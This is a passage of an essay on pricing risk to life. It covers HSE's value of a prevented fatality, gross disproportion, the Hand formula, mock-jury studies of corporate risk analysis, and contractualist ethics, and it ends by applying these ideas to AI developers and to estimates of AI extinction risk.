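The result depends on the choice of factor in UKOPA's examples, which use invented costs and a VPF of £2.5 million. In one example, extra patrols of a pipeline through a suburb would cost £10.2 million per casualty prevented, which is 4.1 times the VPF. Protective slabs over the pipe would cost 3.4 times the VPF. UKOPA concludes that the operator has more to do. With a factor of 2 or 3, the operator could refuse both measures.

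In a rural example, 300 metres of slabs would cost £375,000 and have a ratio of 10.1. UKOPA calls this borderline and tells the operator to check that its assumptions err towards safety. Installing thicker pipe instead would have a ratio of 24.9, which UKOPA regards as clearly too high. UKOPA spreads the cost of the slabs evenly over 40 years and does not discount the benefits. Discounting them at 1.5% would raise the ratio for the slabs to about 13.6, which would make the case look much less borderline.

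### Whether safety deserves extra weight

If £2,264,000 is the right value for preventing a death, requiring anyone to spend ten times as much needs a justification. One is that the person doing the calculation usually gains from underestimating the risk. An operator who underestimates the chance of a leak saves the price of a valve, and the residents bear the consequences. A disproportion factor allows for such errors and for error in the VPF itself.

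The objection to a factor of 10 is that it can require a company to spend £22.6 million to prevent one death. That money might prevent more deaths if spent elsewhere, although the company might instead give it to shareholders. If the company passes the cost on to its customers, they may pay more for safety than they would choose to. A fixed multiple is also a crude allowance for uncertainty, because it is the same for a well-tested valve as for an untested one whose reliability has to be guessed.

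Extra weight can enter the calculation twice, through the VPF and through the factor. HSE's checklist doubles the value of preventing a death from cancer, so adding a factor of 10 makes the test twenty times as strict as one that uses the ordinary value alone. British Rail also used to set a higher VPF for some accidents. The railways now use the road value, which avoids counting the same concern in both the VPF and the factor but does not settle how large the factor should be.

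The legal basis for the extra weight is also disputed. In *Baker v Quantum*, the Supreme Court judge Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that only requires employers to do what is reasonably practicable (Burges Salmon, *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*). Lawyers disagree about whether his remark binds other courts. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent review for the prime minister, recommended replacing gross disproportion with a plain proportionality test. It argued that the case law is inconsistent and that Britain is an outlier in requiring gross disproportion.

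The Taskforce's examples make a stronger case against excessive caution than against the disproportion factor. In one, inspectors reviewing a Japanese-designed reactor questioned the position of its spent fuel pool and suggested alternatives, including a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. The Taskforce calls these alternatives "grossly disproportionate", so the existing test allowed the company to refuse them. It also reports that nuclear operators seldom calculate the costs of safety measures and mostly rely on qualitative arguments, so in most cases there is no calculation for the factor to affect.

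Ministers accepted the recommendation in principle. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define the test in legislation, to consult by summer 2026 and to finalise any changes by the end of the year without reducing protection for workers or the public. It did not say whether the test would keep the word "gross". In July, ONR (2026) began consulting on its own safety principles, including its risk framework. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex oppose the wider nuclear reforms, arguing in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the reforms are based on assumption and play down safety risks.

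### Limits on the use of the sum

HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a complete argument that risk is as low as reasonably practicable. An operator also cannot use one to avoid a specific legal duty, defend poor engineering or justify a risk above the tolerable limit.

Because good practice comes first, an operator can't leave out the gas detectors that similar plants all fit unless it has an alternative that is unequivocally at least as effective. This protects workers and neighbours from cost calculations skewed in the operator's favour, but it can also keep an unnecessary precaution in place once it has become standard. The Taskforce complained of this in the nuclear industry, where operators and inspectors often treat the latest plant's features as requirements for the next one.

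HSE's withdrawn instructions also ruled out choosing a much cheaper option that protected people less if the better one was reasonably practicable. They did allow the operator of an old plant to refuse a measure that every new plant must have, if adding it would cost too much.

Operators make many decisions without this arithmetic. HSE expects a detailed analysis mainly where good practice is missing, out of date or hard to apply to a complicated site. The disproportion factor therefore matters most for unusual hazards, which also tend to have the least reliable accident records.

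### American practice and the Hand formula

American agencies generally use the plain comparison. Federal agencies such as the Department of Transportation have long compared the extra cost of a measure with the value of the lives it would save. *As Low As Reasonably Practicable (ALARP) Risk-informed Decision Framework* (Haine, 2015), a staff paper for California's utilities regulator, found that few American organisations use ALARP. The US Army Corps of Engineers has applied it since 2009, and the nuclear regulator has a similar principle for radiation doses.

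The American test may still be as strict as the British one. The middle American value for 2015, about £7 million, is roughly three times HSE's current one, so an American analyst with a factor of 1 would approve about the same spending per prevented death as a British analyst with a factor of 3. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis also counts costs to everyone, whereas HSE's test counts only the operator's.

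Haine wanted California to consider ALARP because arguments over how much its utilities should spend on safety, and how much customers should pay for it, tended to become subjective. A common method would make those arguments easier to follow, but they would still be partly subjective because someone would have to choose the disproportion factor.

American negligence law contains a version of the same comparison. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a badly secured barge drifted away and damaged other boats. Judge Learned Hand said that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away, the gravity of the injury if it did, and the burden of adequate precautions. Lawyers write this as a formula, in which a defendant is negligent if

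B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the loss and L its size. When a precaution only reduces the probability, P is the reduction. The formula amounts to a disproportion factor of 1. At HSE's value, P × L for the tank's second valve is about £10,200 and B is £20,000, so omitting the valve would not be negligent under the formula, but it would be unlawful under the British test with a factor of 2.

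Judges seldom tell jurors about the formula. They ask what an ordinarily careful person would have done, and the jurors' answers may differ from the formula's result. In a 2025 *Yale Law Journal* article, Christopher Jaeger found that people give expected harm more weight and the cost of precautions less weight than the formula does, even when they know all three of its quantities. This weighting resembles the British rule's.

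### Juries and companies that do the sum

If a company works out in advance what safety measures would cost, a victim's lawyer may later show that record to a jury. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, after passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu were severely burned. Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's analysis of the fire risks and of what it would cost to change the design.

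The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a car whose rear fuel tank could ignite. According to the Cato Institute's *Pricing Lives*, Ford valued each burn death at $200,000, based on court compensation awards. Ford calculated that an $11-per-car design change would cost three times the value of the lives it would save. Valuing each death above about $600,000 would have reversed the result, as would applying a disproportion factor of 10 to Ford's low value. Ford's mistake can therefore be seen as a bad estimate as much as a bad method, but many people found the method itself repugnant.

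*Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) tested that reaction on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each considered an account of a car accident and decided whether the company deserved punitive damages. The accounts differed in whether and how the company had analysed the risk beforehand, including the value it placed on a life.

Participants imposed punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed risk against cost, even if its analysis was sound. They also imposed larger penalties on companies that followed government procedure and used a higher value of life. *Corporate Risk Analysis* explains this as anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. A company that values lives highly will usually adopt more safety measures, but if it rejects one and somebody dies, its high value may give jurors a larger figure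 to start from.

Viscusi (2002) ran two more experiments. Mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, though the size of the awards depended on how the lawyers presented the analysis. In the second experiment, participants were unwilling or unable to follow model jury instructions meant to produce economically efficient awards.

Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that the 2000 result should surprise nobody after the Pinto controversy. His point leaves open that jurors may think it worse for a company to foresee deaths and accept them than never to have looked for them. The larger award would then express a moral judgement rather than a miscalculation. Viscusi calls such awards inefficient, which assumes that jurors should aim to make companies spend the right amount on safety.

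The participants in the 2000 experiment also answered a survey instead of hearing a trial and debating the verdict. Debate might not have made them more lenient, since deliberation made awards larger and less predictable in other mock-jury experiments by Viscusi, Cass Sunstein and colleagues. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Richard Lempert criticised related research in which Reid Hastie and Viscusi claimed that jurors judge risks badly because an accident seems more likely once it has happened.

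If real juries behave as these participants did, an American company has a reason to avoid writing the calculation down, or doing it at all. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that General Motors, which recalled cars in 2014 over faulty ignition switches, neglected systematic safety analysis because of the hostile treatment such analyses receive in court. The explanation is plausible, but a company can neglect safety for many other reasons, and the experiments did not measure how managers respond to jurors' behavior.

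Viscusi proposes that companies use the government's value of a prevented fatality, which was $9.1 million for transport policy at the time, and receive legal protection for their risk analyses in return. This would have ruled out the $200,000 that Ford used. A company could still use the right value but assume too low a probability of fire, so a court would still need to examine the engineering. British operators under safety case regimes are less free to leave their reasoning unwritten, because they must show it to the regulator before anyone is hurt.

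## Who gains, who bears the risk and who was asked

Comparing the price of a valve with the deaths it would prevent combines money and risk that fall on different people. The company buys the valve, its customers may pay more, and the residents live with the danger. Economists justify this with the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A project passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay.

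A stricter test, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, would pass a project only if nobody lost by it. Almost every road and power station would fail. Defenders of the weaker test expect gains and losses to even out over many projects, so that someone who loses from one road gains from the next. This is plausible for roads, which most people use, but less so for hazardous plants, because people who can only afford cheap land may have one plant after another built near them.

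### Forty neighbours and 100,000 customers

Suppose a company wants to build a new gas store and has no affordable way left to make it safer. The store would save 100,000 customers £1 a year each for 25 years, or £2.5 million. Forty people who live nearby and buy no gas from the company would each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, the most that HSE's guideline allows for the public. That adds up to 0.1 expected deaths over 25 years, or £226,400 at HSE's current value of a prevented fatality. The gains are eleven times the harm, so the store easily passes the compensation test.

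Over those 25 years, each customer saves £25 and each resident has about a 1 in 400 chance of dying because of the store. The table compares this outcome with two others that have the same total.

| | Residents bear the risk unpaid | Customers pay the residents | Customers share the risk equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving for each customer | £1 a year | 91p a year | £1 a year |
| Payment to each resident | None | £226 a year | None, as they face no risk |
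| Highest yearly risk to anyone | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 25 million |
| Gains minus harm over 25 years | £2.27 million | £2.27 million | £2.27 million |

An official who looked only at the bottom row would have no reason to prefer one column to another.

The payment of £226 is probably too low. HSE's value comes mainly from what people would pay to reduce a risk, but the residents would be accepting a new one. In the 1997 survey behind that value, people wanted about six times as much compensation for an injury as they would pay to cure it. If the same ratio held for a risk of death, each resident would want about £1,450 a year. The customers could still afford that, at 58p each, but the test doesn't require them to pay it.

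British officials consider more than the total. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) lists unequal and involuntary exposure to risk among the reasons for government to intervene, and states that the distributional effects of a policy should be "acceptable". An official could use this to object to the first column, but the guidance gives no figure for how unequal is too unequal. HSE does set a numerical limit on individual risk, which the gas store just meets.

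### Statistical and identified lives

The residents might also object to anyone deciding their safety by calculation. Heinzerling, an American law professor, argues in *The Rights of Statistical People* (2000) that people have a right not to be harmed by others, and that cost-benefit analysis makes this right depend on how much it would cost the others to stop. She points out that nobody would let a man shoot someone because the killing was worth $10 million to him and the official value of life was lower. Yet when a factory's pollution kills people, many argue that the factory may carry on if stopping would cost more than the value placed on the lives lost.

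Analysts usually say they put a price on statistical lives, meaning deaths they expect among people nobody can name in advance, and never on the life of an identified person. Heinzerling looks for a meaning of "statistical" that would justify treating the two differently and finds none.

Knowing who the victim is, as with a trapped miner, does not seem to fully explain why people care more about some victims than others. When cyanide was found in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, nobody knew who would swallow the next one, yet this did not soften the public response. People in large cities also walk past homeless people whose faces they can see and whose need is obvious. Heinzerling suspects that people care more about victims they identify *with*, which would be a poor basis for deciding whom to protect.

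Another possibility is that the deaths are uncertain. Heinzerling replies that an analyst who doubts a forecast of ten deaths should change the forecast. Putting a price on each death, or a lower price on the deaths of older people, does not correct a bad estimate of their number.

Economists answer that a statistical life is only a collection of small risks, so nobody is pricing a life. Heinzerling argues that analysts don't keep to this. They discount the value of preventing a cancer death from the date when the victim would probably die, although the risk began with the exposure. They also divide the value of a statistical life into years. The US Food and Drug Administration took a value of $5 million, based mostly on male manual workers of about 30, and spread it over their remaining 44.2 years to get $368,000 for a year of life. It adjusted this for disability and used the result to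 assess a rule on breast cancer screening.

She argues less convincingly that officials leave out the value of life itself, and should add something for the death to the value of the risk. The amount someone would pay to avoid a risk of dying already depends on how much worse they think death is than survival, so adding the loss of life would count it twice. The comparison with the gunman also leaves out his intention to kill, which matters in law and in most people's moral judgement.

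Her point about timing is stronger. When courts put a money value on a death to compensate a family, the person has already died, and the alternative is to pay the family nothing. An official who sets a price in advance may be deciding whether someone dies. Heinzerling quotes John Broome, who wrote in 1978 that no finite sum could compensate a person for their death, because money is no good to the dead. The compensation test therefore gives an answer for the gas store only while nobody knows which residents it will kill. If the company knew their names, the payment those residents would require could be unlimited.

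In *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), a longer attack on cost-benefit analysis in environmental law, Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman argue that life, health and nature have no meaningful price, and that assigning one disguises a moral choice as a technical result. They prefer rules such as requiring the best available pollution controls. Britain's requirement to follow good practice works in a similar way, but somebody still has to decide when a control is too expensive to count as available.

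### Risk without benefit

Hansson, who also defended Sweden's Vision Zero, would protect the residents differently. He presumes that people have a right not to have others impose risks on them. An absolute right would end road traffic and most industry, so he allows others to expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

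Driving can meet this condition, since drivers endanger one another and most of them gain from being able to drive. The gas store does not meet it on its own, because the residents get nothing in return. The company could argue that the residents belong to a larger system in which other people live near the plants that make their medicines and electricity. This may be true, but the wider the system, the easier it is to say that everyone benefits. To meet Hansson's condition, the company would have to show that these residents do better under the system as a whole, and that the system does not regularly place the risks on people like them.

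Consent would be a simpler justification. People accept greater risks when they choose them, as even Starr's critics agreed, and a resident who takes £1,450 a year to live by the gas store has at least made a choice. But requiring each resident's consent gives each of them a veto, and a resident who can't afford to move has little bargaining power.

### Judging by prospects or by losses

Philosophers have worked on the same problem through T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints one at a time and do not add them up, so no number of people with headaches can outweigh one person's death.

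The theory is straightforward when everyone knows what will happen. When they don't, contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand ("ex ante") or by the losses that follow ("ex post"). The best-known defence of the first view is Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's central example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of these vaccines:

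- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children in full health, but 1,000 children, whom the doctors can already identify, will die.

With vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will die. An ex post contractualist compares the complaint of a child who dies with that of a child who has a paralysed leg, and chooses vaccine 1. Frick instead asks which vaccine is best for each child. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, vaccine 2 offers every child an expected 9.99, compared with 8 for vaccine 1. Afterwards the doctors can tell every family that they did what was best for their child on the information they had. If they choose vaccine 3, they can't say this to the families of the 1,000 identified children, so Frick rejects it.

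Rüger objects that this makes too much depend on whether anyone knows who the victim will be. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavier glass. He will either shoot at the ordinary box and kill the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with injuries that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that she should be saved. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 under the first option and 9.52 under the second, so Frick's reasoning favours letting the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why opaque boxes should make that permissible.

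The ex post view has the opposite problem, because it seems to prohibit almost everything. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from an aircraft. Ten million people like him live under flight paths, each with a one in a million lifetime chance of such an injury, so about ten of them will suffer one. If a lost arm always outweighs a missed flight, then flying is impermissible for everyone.

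Endörfer would allow the activity on condition that victims receive compensation for the harm they actually suffer. He argues that Frick's approach can't explain why Jeb should get this. Suppose £500,000 would compensate Jeb for the injury. Frick's approach judges his complaint beforehand, when it was worth one millionth of that, so 50p would have settled it and he would have no further claim after losing his arm. Endörfer calls this callous. His solution doesn't help people killed by the debris, although their families could receive something.

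Ex ante and ex post contractualists might reach the same result about the gas store. Judged beforehand, each resident has a complaint worth £5,660 at HSE's value of a prevented fatality, while the strongest opposing complaint is from a customer who would lose £25. Frick's ex ante method therefore counts against the store, although the total favours it by eleven to one. Endörfer leaves complaints undiscounted only where someone is nearly certain to suffer the harm. The store would most likely kill nobody in 25 years, so an ex post contractualist might also discount the residents' complaints and count them against the store.

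Others have looked for a position between the two. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends discounting by objective risk instead of by what anyone knows. This seems to protect the hostage in the ordinary glass box, who is certain to die whether or not the boxes are opaque.

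### The case for using a price

Viscusi and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend putting a price on risk as a way of respecting people's own choices. Suppose a new rule on drinking water reduces each customer's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 and adds £100 to each bill. If customers would pay only £20 for that reduction, each pays £80 more than it is worth to them, money they would rather have spent on something else, perhaps better food or safer tyres.

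This is a good reply when the people at risk also pay for the protection. It doesn't work for the gas store, where the residents bear the risk and the customers save the money. Sunstein accepts that such cases are harder. If a company pays for a safety measure and can't pass on the cost, the people it protects may gain even when it costs far more than they would have paid.

Inconsistent spending also leads to avoidable deaths. The gas tank's third valve would cost about £44 million per death prevented. That £44 million would prevent 22 deaths if it could go to road improvements that cost £2 million per death prevented. In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year by moving money between 185 life-saving measures. Heinzerling and Ackerman objected that many of the expensive measures had never taken effect, so there was no money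 to move from them. Even so, a government that runs both hospitals and roads can hardly defend paying twenty times as much to save a life in one as in the other. HM Treasury recommends common values for this reason, and expects them to increase spending on safety in some areas and reduce it in others.

Defenders of pricing add that nobody can avoid putting a value on life. An owner who refuses to spend £20,000 on a valve that would prevent 0.0045 deaths has treated a prevented death as worth less than £4.4 million, even if nobody did the calculation. A regulator who requires the valve has treated a prevented death as worth at least that much. An outsider can calculate a price from any such decision, but that doesn't show that the price was the reason for it. The regulator may have required the valve because the residents never agreed to the risk, and might have decided differently if they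 had chosen it.

Analysts can also put a price on preventing a death without basing the decision on that price alone. Little and MacLennan (2026), in *Valuing Global Safety Topic Note #1*, written for the safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, describe a £10,000 grant towards a safer way for ships' pilots to climb between moving vessels. Nobody could predict how many accidents it would prevent. At about £2.4 million per prevented death, the grant would be worth making if it prevented 0.004 deaths, so the charity only had to judge whether that was plausible. They also cite a framework that requires monetary analysis to be ethically defensible and responsive to the people it affects.

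### Income and borders

Willingness to pay rises with wealth. If a rich person would pay £100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and a poor person would pay £10, the implied values of preventing a death are £10 million and £1 million. A government that used these values would spend ten times as much to protect the rich person. Viscusi accepted part of this conclusion in 1994, when he wrote that American transport officials should value the lives of airline passengers more highly than the lives of people who die in car crashes, because airline passengers have higher incomes.

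Most governments use one national value instead, which gives everyone's death the same weight. A single value can still disadvantage poor people when they pay for the protection themselves, because a rule based on the average may make them buy more safety than they want. Poor people gain when somebody else pays. Heinzerling describes proposals to base the value on people of median wealth or on a representative sample of the population, but notes that wealth would still affect the result.

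Using a single value within each country can still leave lives in richer countries valued more highly than lives in poorer ones. *Valuing Global Safety Topic Note #3* (Little and MacLennan, 2026) gives illustrative values for a prevented death of about $1 million in a low- or middle-income country and $7.1–8.5 million in a high-income one. A charity that used these values would prefer preventing one death in the richer country to preventing five in the poorer one. Little and MacLennan call this an "equity trap". They recommend that a funder choosing between countries use the same value for a prevented death everywhere, but adjust lost wages and public costs to local conditions.

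For decisions within one country, they allow values adjusted to local prices. This makes sense because a poor country that had to spend up to $7 million of its own money on each death prevented in factories might have to close clinics that save lives for much less.

That reason does not apply when a company in a rich country endangers people across the border in a poor one. The poor country isn't paying for the protection, so a high value takes no money from its clinics. A low value would give the company an incentive to put its most dangerous plants near the border, where each death would count for a seventh as much.

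### Whether dreaded deaths should count for more

People fear some deaths more than others, and HSE commissioned research on whether the values it places on preventing a death should reflect this. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reports the results. In one of the studies, 78 people in four British cities had to choose which of two risks of death to increase, usually by 10 or 30 in 50 million. The researchers then made the increase in the chosen risk larger until the person switched to the other. Someone who finds an extra 10 in 50 million risk of dying on a train as bad as an extra 30 in 50 million risk of dying as a pedestrian treats the train death as three times as bad.

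The participants first answered knowing only how large each risk already was. They then answered again with the causes of death named, and the difference between the two sets of answers measured dread. Murder, train accidents, drowning and fires in public places produced clear dread, pedestrian accidents produced little or none, and the results for hazardous plants were mixed.

Chilton and colleagues nevertheless advised HSE to use the same value for all the causes of death they studied. Earlier surveys had found that people placed little or no extra value on preventing deaths on trains or in public fires. The researchers concluded that the already low level of these risks cancelled out the dread people felt about them. This explanation fits their data but is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the VPF, in which the existing level of an everyday risk makes almost no difference to what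 someone should pay to reduce it. The case for a uniform value therefore depends on treating the participants' response to low risks as a real preference rather than a mistake.

In a second study, people chose, as citizens, which deaths the government should prevent first. They gave priority to victims under 40, to those who would suffer serious pain for three to five years before dying, and to those who were not to blame. They put rail passengers well ahead of drivers who had caused their own accidents. When the researchers assumed in their model that someone else was at fault, preventing a rail death was worth only 1.16 times as much as preventing a driver's death. Much of the apparent special concern about trains may therefore be concern for people who did nothing to cause the danger. The forty residents are also in that position.

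### People at risk from AI

An AI developer decides how much risk to take, and its investors and users receive most of the immediate benefit. Users accept terms of service, but people who have never used the system haven't agreed to anything, and they could die in a cyberattack or epidemic that the system helped cause. They may gain from AI indirectly, for example through new medicines. Under Hansson's condition, the developer would have to show that such benefits are likely to reach the people at risk, including those in countries that can't afford the medicines.

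Contractualists would probably treat everyday harms and rare disasters differently. If hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots for medical advice, bad answers will almost certainly kill some of them, so the dispute between Frick and his critics applies in full. Most of the people at risk are at least users who hope to benefit. A disaster within the illustrative limit from Buhl and colleagues is much less likely. If a disaster with a probability of 1 in 10 million a year killed exactly 1,000 of the world's eight billion people, each person's yearly risk would be about 1 in 80 trillion. No individual has much of a complaint about a risk that small, but each person's risk rises in proportion to the number of deaths.

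Endörfer's remedy, compensation, also becomes harder to provide as the harm grows. At HSE's value, the largest technology companies could pay for a thousand deaths, at about £2.3 billion, but almost no company could pay the £2.3 trillion for a million. The total would also depend on whose values the developer used, since local values would be much lower for most of the people it endangers than for its customers.

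Governments can accept risks on behalf of people who have not agreed individually. If a British government accepts too much risk from nuclear power, voters can remove it. A farmer in Bangladesh has no vote over an AI developer in California or the officials who regulate it.

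## Pricing a risk of human extinction against the benefits of AI

The value of a prevented fatality (VPF) can be used as a rate only when the risk is small. At HSE's value of £2,264,000, avoiding a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death is worth £2.26 to a person, and avoiding a 1 in 1,000 risk is worth £2,264. Avoiding a 1 in 10 risk would be worth £226,400, which is more than many people have.

The rate assumes that a payment is too small to change what another pound is worth to the person who makes it. Someone who gives up a third of everything they own becomes poorer, so each further pound matters more to them, and they will pay less than the rate implies to avoid a risk. People who are paid a large sum to accept a risk need more than the rate implies, because each further pound matters less to them as they get richer.

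Suppose someone has £500,000, counting future earnings, and nobody to leave it to. Doubling their wealth would cut the value of another pound to a quarter. If w is their wealth as a multiple of the present £500,000, a utility of u(w) = 5.528 − 1/w, with death at zero, gives HSE's rate for tiny risks. The most they would pay to remove a risk p, and the least they would accept to run it, then follow from two equations, with both sums as fractions of £500,000:

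u(1 − payment) = (1 − p) × u(1)

(1 − p) × u(1 + compensation) = u(1)

| Risk of death | VPF × risk | Most they would pay to avoid it | Least they would accept to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | £2.26 | £2.26 | £2.26 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £2,264 | £2,254 | £2,277 |
| 1 in 100 | £22,640 | £21,700 | £24,000 |
| 1 in 10 | £226,400 | £156,000 | £506,000 |
| 1 in 5 | £452,800 | £238,000 | No sum is enough |

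Above a risk of about 18%, even unlimited wealth would not make up for the greater chance of dying. The risks in the British guidelines, at 1 in 1,000 a year or less, are small enough for the simple multiplication, but some estimates of the risk from AI are too large for it. Compensation is the measure that grows without limit, and, as with the gas store, it is the more natural one when a developer imposes the risk on other people.

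### Eight billion people

If all eight billion people alive would each pay £2.26 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, avoiding that chance is worth about £18 billion. By the same reasoning, the illustrative AI limit from Buhl and colleagues, 1 in 10 million a year, would allow an extinction risk that would be worth about £1.8 billion a year to avoid.

The sum uses a British value for everyone, although people in poorer countries would pay much less. It also treats extinction as a large number of separate deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of losing eight billion people counts as 8,000 expected deaths, the same as the certain deaths of 8,000 people. Many would say that extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths, because it also ends every family, language and project, and prevents anyone from being born later. The sum also depends on knowing that the probability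 is one in a million.

At a 1% chance of extinction, the same multiplication gives £181 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. People could still pay that over several decades, but they could not pay the amount for a 10% chance.

### The dismal theorem

The expected loss from extinction is finite because it counts at most eight billion deaths. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that an expected loss may not be finite without such a cap, a result he called the dismal theorem.

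The theorem combines a fat tail, in which the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss grows, with a utility that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The table compares a fat tail with a thin one, assuming that utility is −1 divided by consumption and that present consumption is 1.

| Consumption falls to | Utility | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: probability × utility | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: probability × utility |
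|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | −10 | 1 in 100 | −0.1 | 1 in 100 | −0.1 |
| 1/100 | −100 | 1 in 1,000 | −0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | −0.01 |
| 1/1,000 | −1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −0.1 | 1 in 100 million | −0.00001 |

Disasters beyond the first few rows hardly change the total when the tail is thin, but when it is fat, every further row adds another −0.1, so the total falls without limit. Similarly, a frequency-number line with a slope of −1 sets no limit on expected deaths.

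Weitzman expected fat tails because nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Researchers have to estimate the spread of global warming outcomes from limited data, and the true spread could be much larger than their estimate. Extreme warming is therefore more likely than it would be under a bell curve of known width, where it could be dismissed. More data reduce this problem but don't remove it. Weitzman concluded that this kind of uncertainty could matter more to climate policy than the choice of discount rate, which economists had argued about for years.

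The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and people are risk-averse enough that losses grow faster than their probabilities fall. The theorem also implies that a society should give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, which no society does about asteroids. Robert Pindyck objected to the assumption that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that value has a limit, he argued, the expected loss is finite, and a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. *Keys to Economics of Global Warming* argues that Weitzman treated all climate scenarios as equally likely and assumed that governments would not respond.

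Weitzman replied to Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). In a later symposium with Nordhaus and Pindyck, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. This retreat is sensible, because the infinite result depends on the utility function, and rare extremes can dominate an expected loss even when that loss is finite.

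Limiting how bad death can be is one way to get a finite answer. The theorem contains a parameter that sets such a limit and works like a value of a statistical life (VSL, the American name for the VPF). In the example with the fat tail, the total is −0.3 if we stop at a thousandth of present consumption and −0.6 if we stop at a millionth. The limit therefore has a large effect on the answer, but the VSL is weak evidence for where to put it, because people reveal a VSL by trading money against small risks, while the limit depends on how bad it would be for everyone to die.

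### People who might never be born

The limit would be much higher if it included future generations. Suppose 100 million people would be born every year for the next million years, and each counted as much as a living person. Avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then be worth £226 trillion instead of £18 billion.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that this kind of reasoning would require governments to reduce the risk of extinction even when doing so places extreme burdens on people now alive, a requirement that a democratic government can't act on. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, done for the benefit of present citizens, already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

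Some philosophers would leave out the unborn on principle. They hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who never exists doesn't miss anything. But policies also affect who is born. If a government buries waste that will leak in 300 years, the policy may change who meets whom, so that the leak's victims would not have existed without the policy. On a strict person-affecting view, the policy then made nobody worse off, although most people would call it wrong. Defenders can reply that people have a claim not to be harmed once they exist, but no claim to be created. The leak would then be wrong, but the lives that extinction prevents would still be given no weight.

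Discounting is one compromise between ignoring future people and counting them in full. At HSE's rate of 1.5% a year, an endless series of 100 million births a year counts as much as 6.7 billion people today, so including the unborn would not quite double the total. But HSE discounts partly because people prefer to have their own benefits sooner, and that is a poor reason to give less weight to other people who will live later. The VPF can't settle how much weight to give them, because it is based on what people would pay to reduce their own risks, and people who haven't been born can't be surveyed.

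### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones put the benefits of AI into the same calculation as the risk. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a society uses AI for T years. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Starting from consumption c₀, the society's expected utility is proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

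The first part is the chance of surviving, and the second is the utility of the higher consumption that survivors enjoy from then on. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the gain in consumption exceeds the expected loss of life, and the best stopping point is where

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, and u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Jones takes a year of life to be worth about $250,000 to an average American who consumes $40,000, a ratio of about 6. He supposes AI would raise growth to 10% a year, and tries extinction risks of 1% and 2% a year, which he calls completely made up. At 1%, the right-hand side is 10, so society should use AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption.

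How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if it is 2 and an eighth if it is 3. For γ above 1, Jones uses

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where ū is a constant that makes life better than death. With today's consumption as 1 and γ at 2, the ratio is 7c − 1. It is 6 today and reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a rise of 57%.

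| Curvature, γ | Best rise in consumption | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

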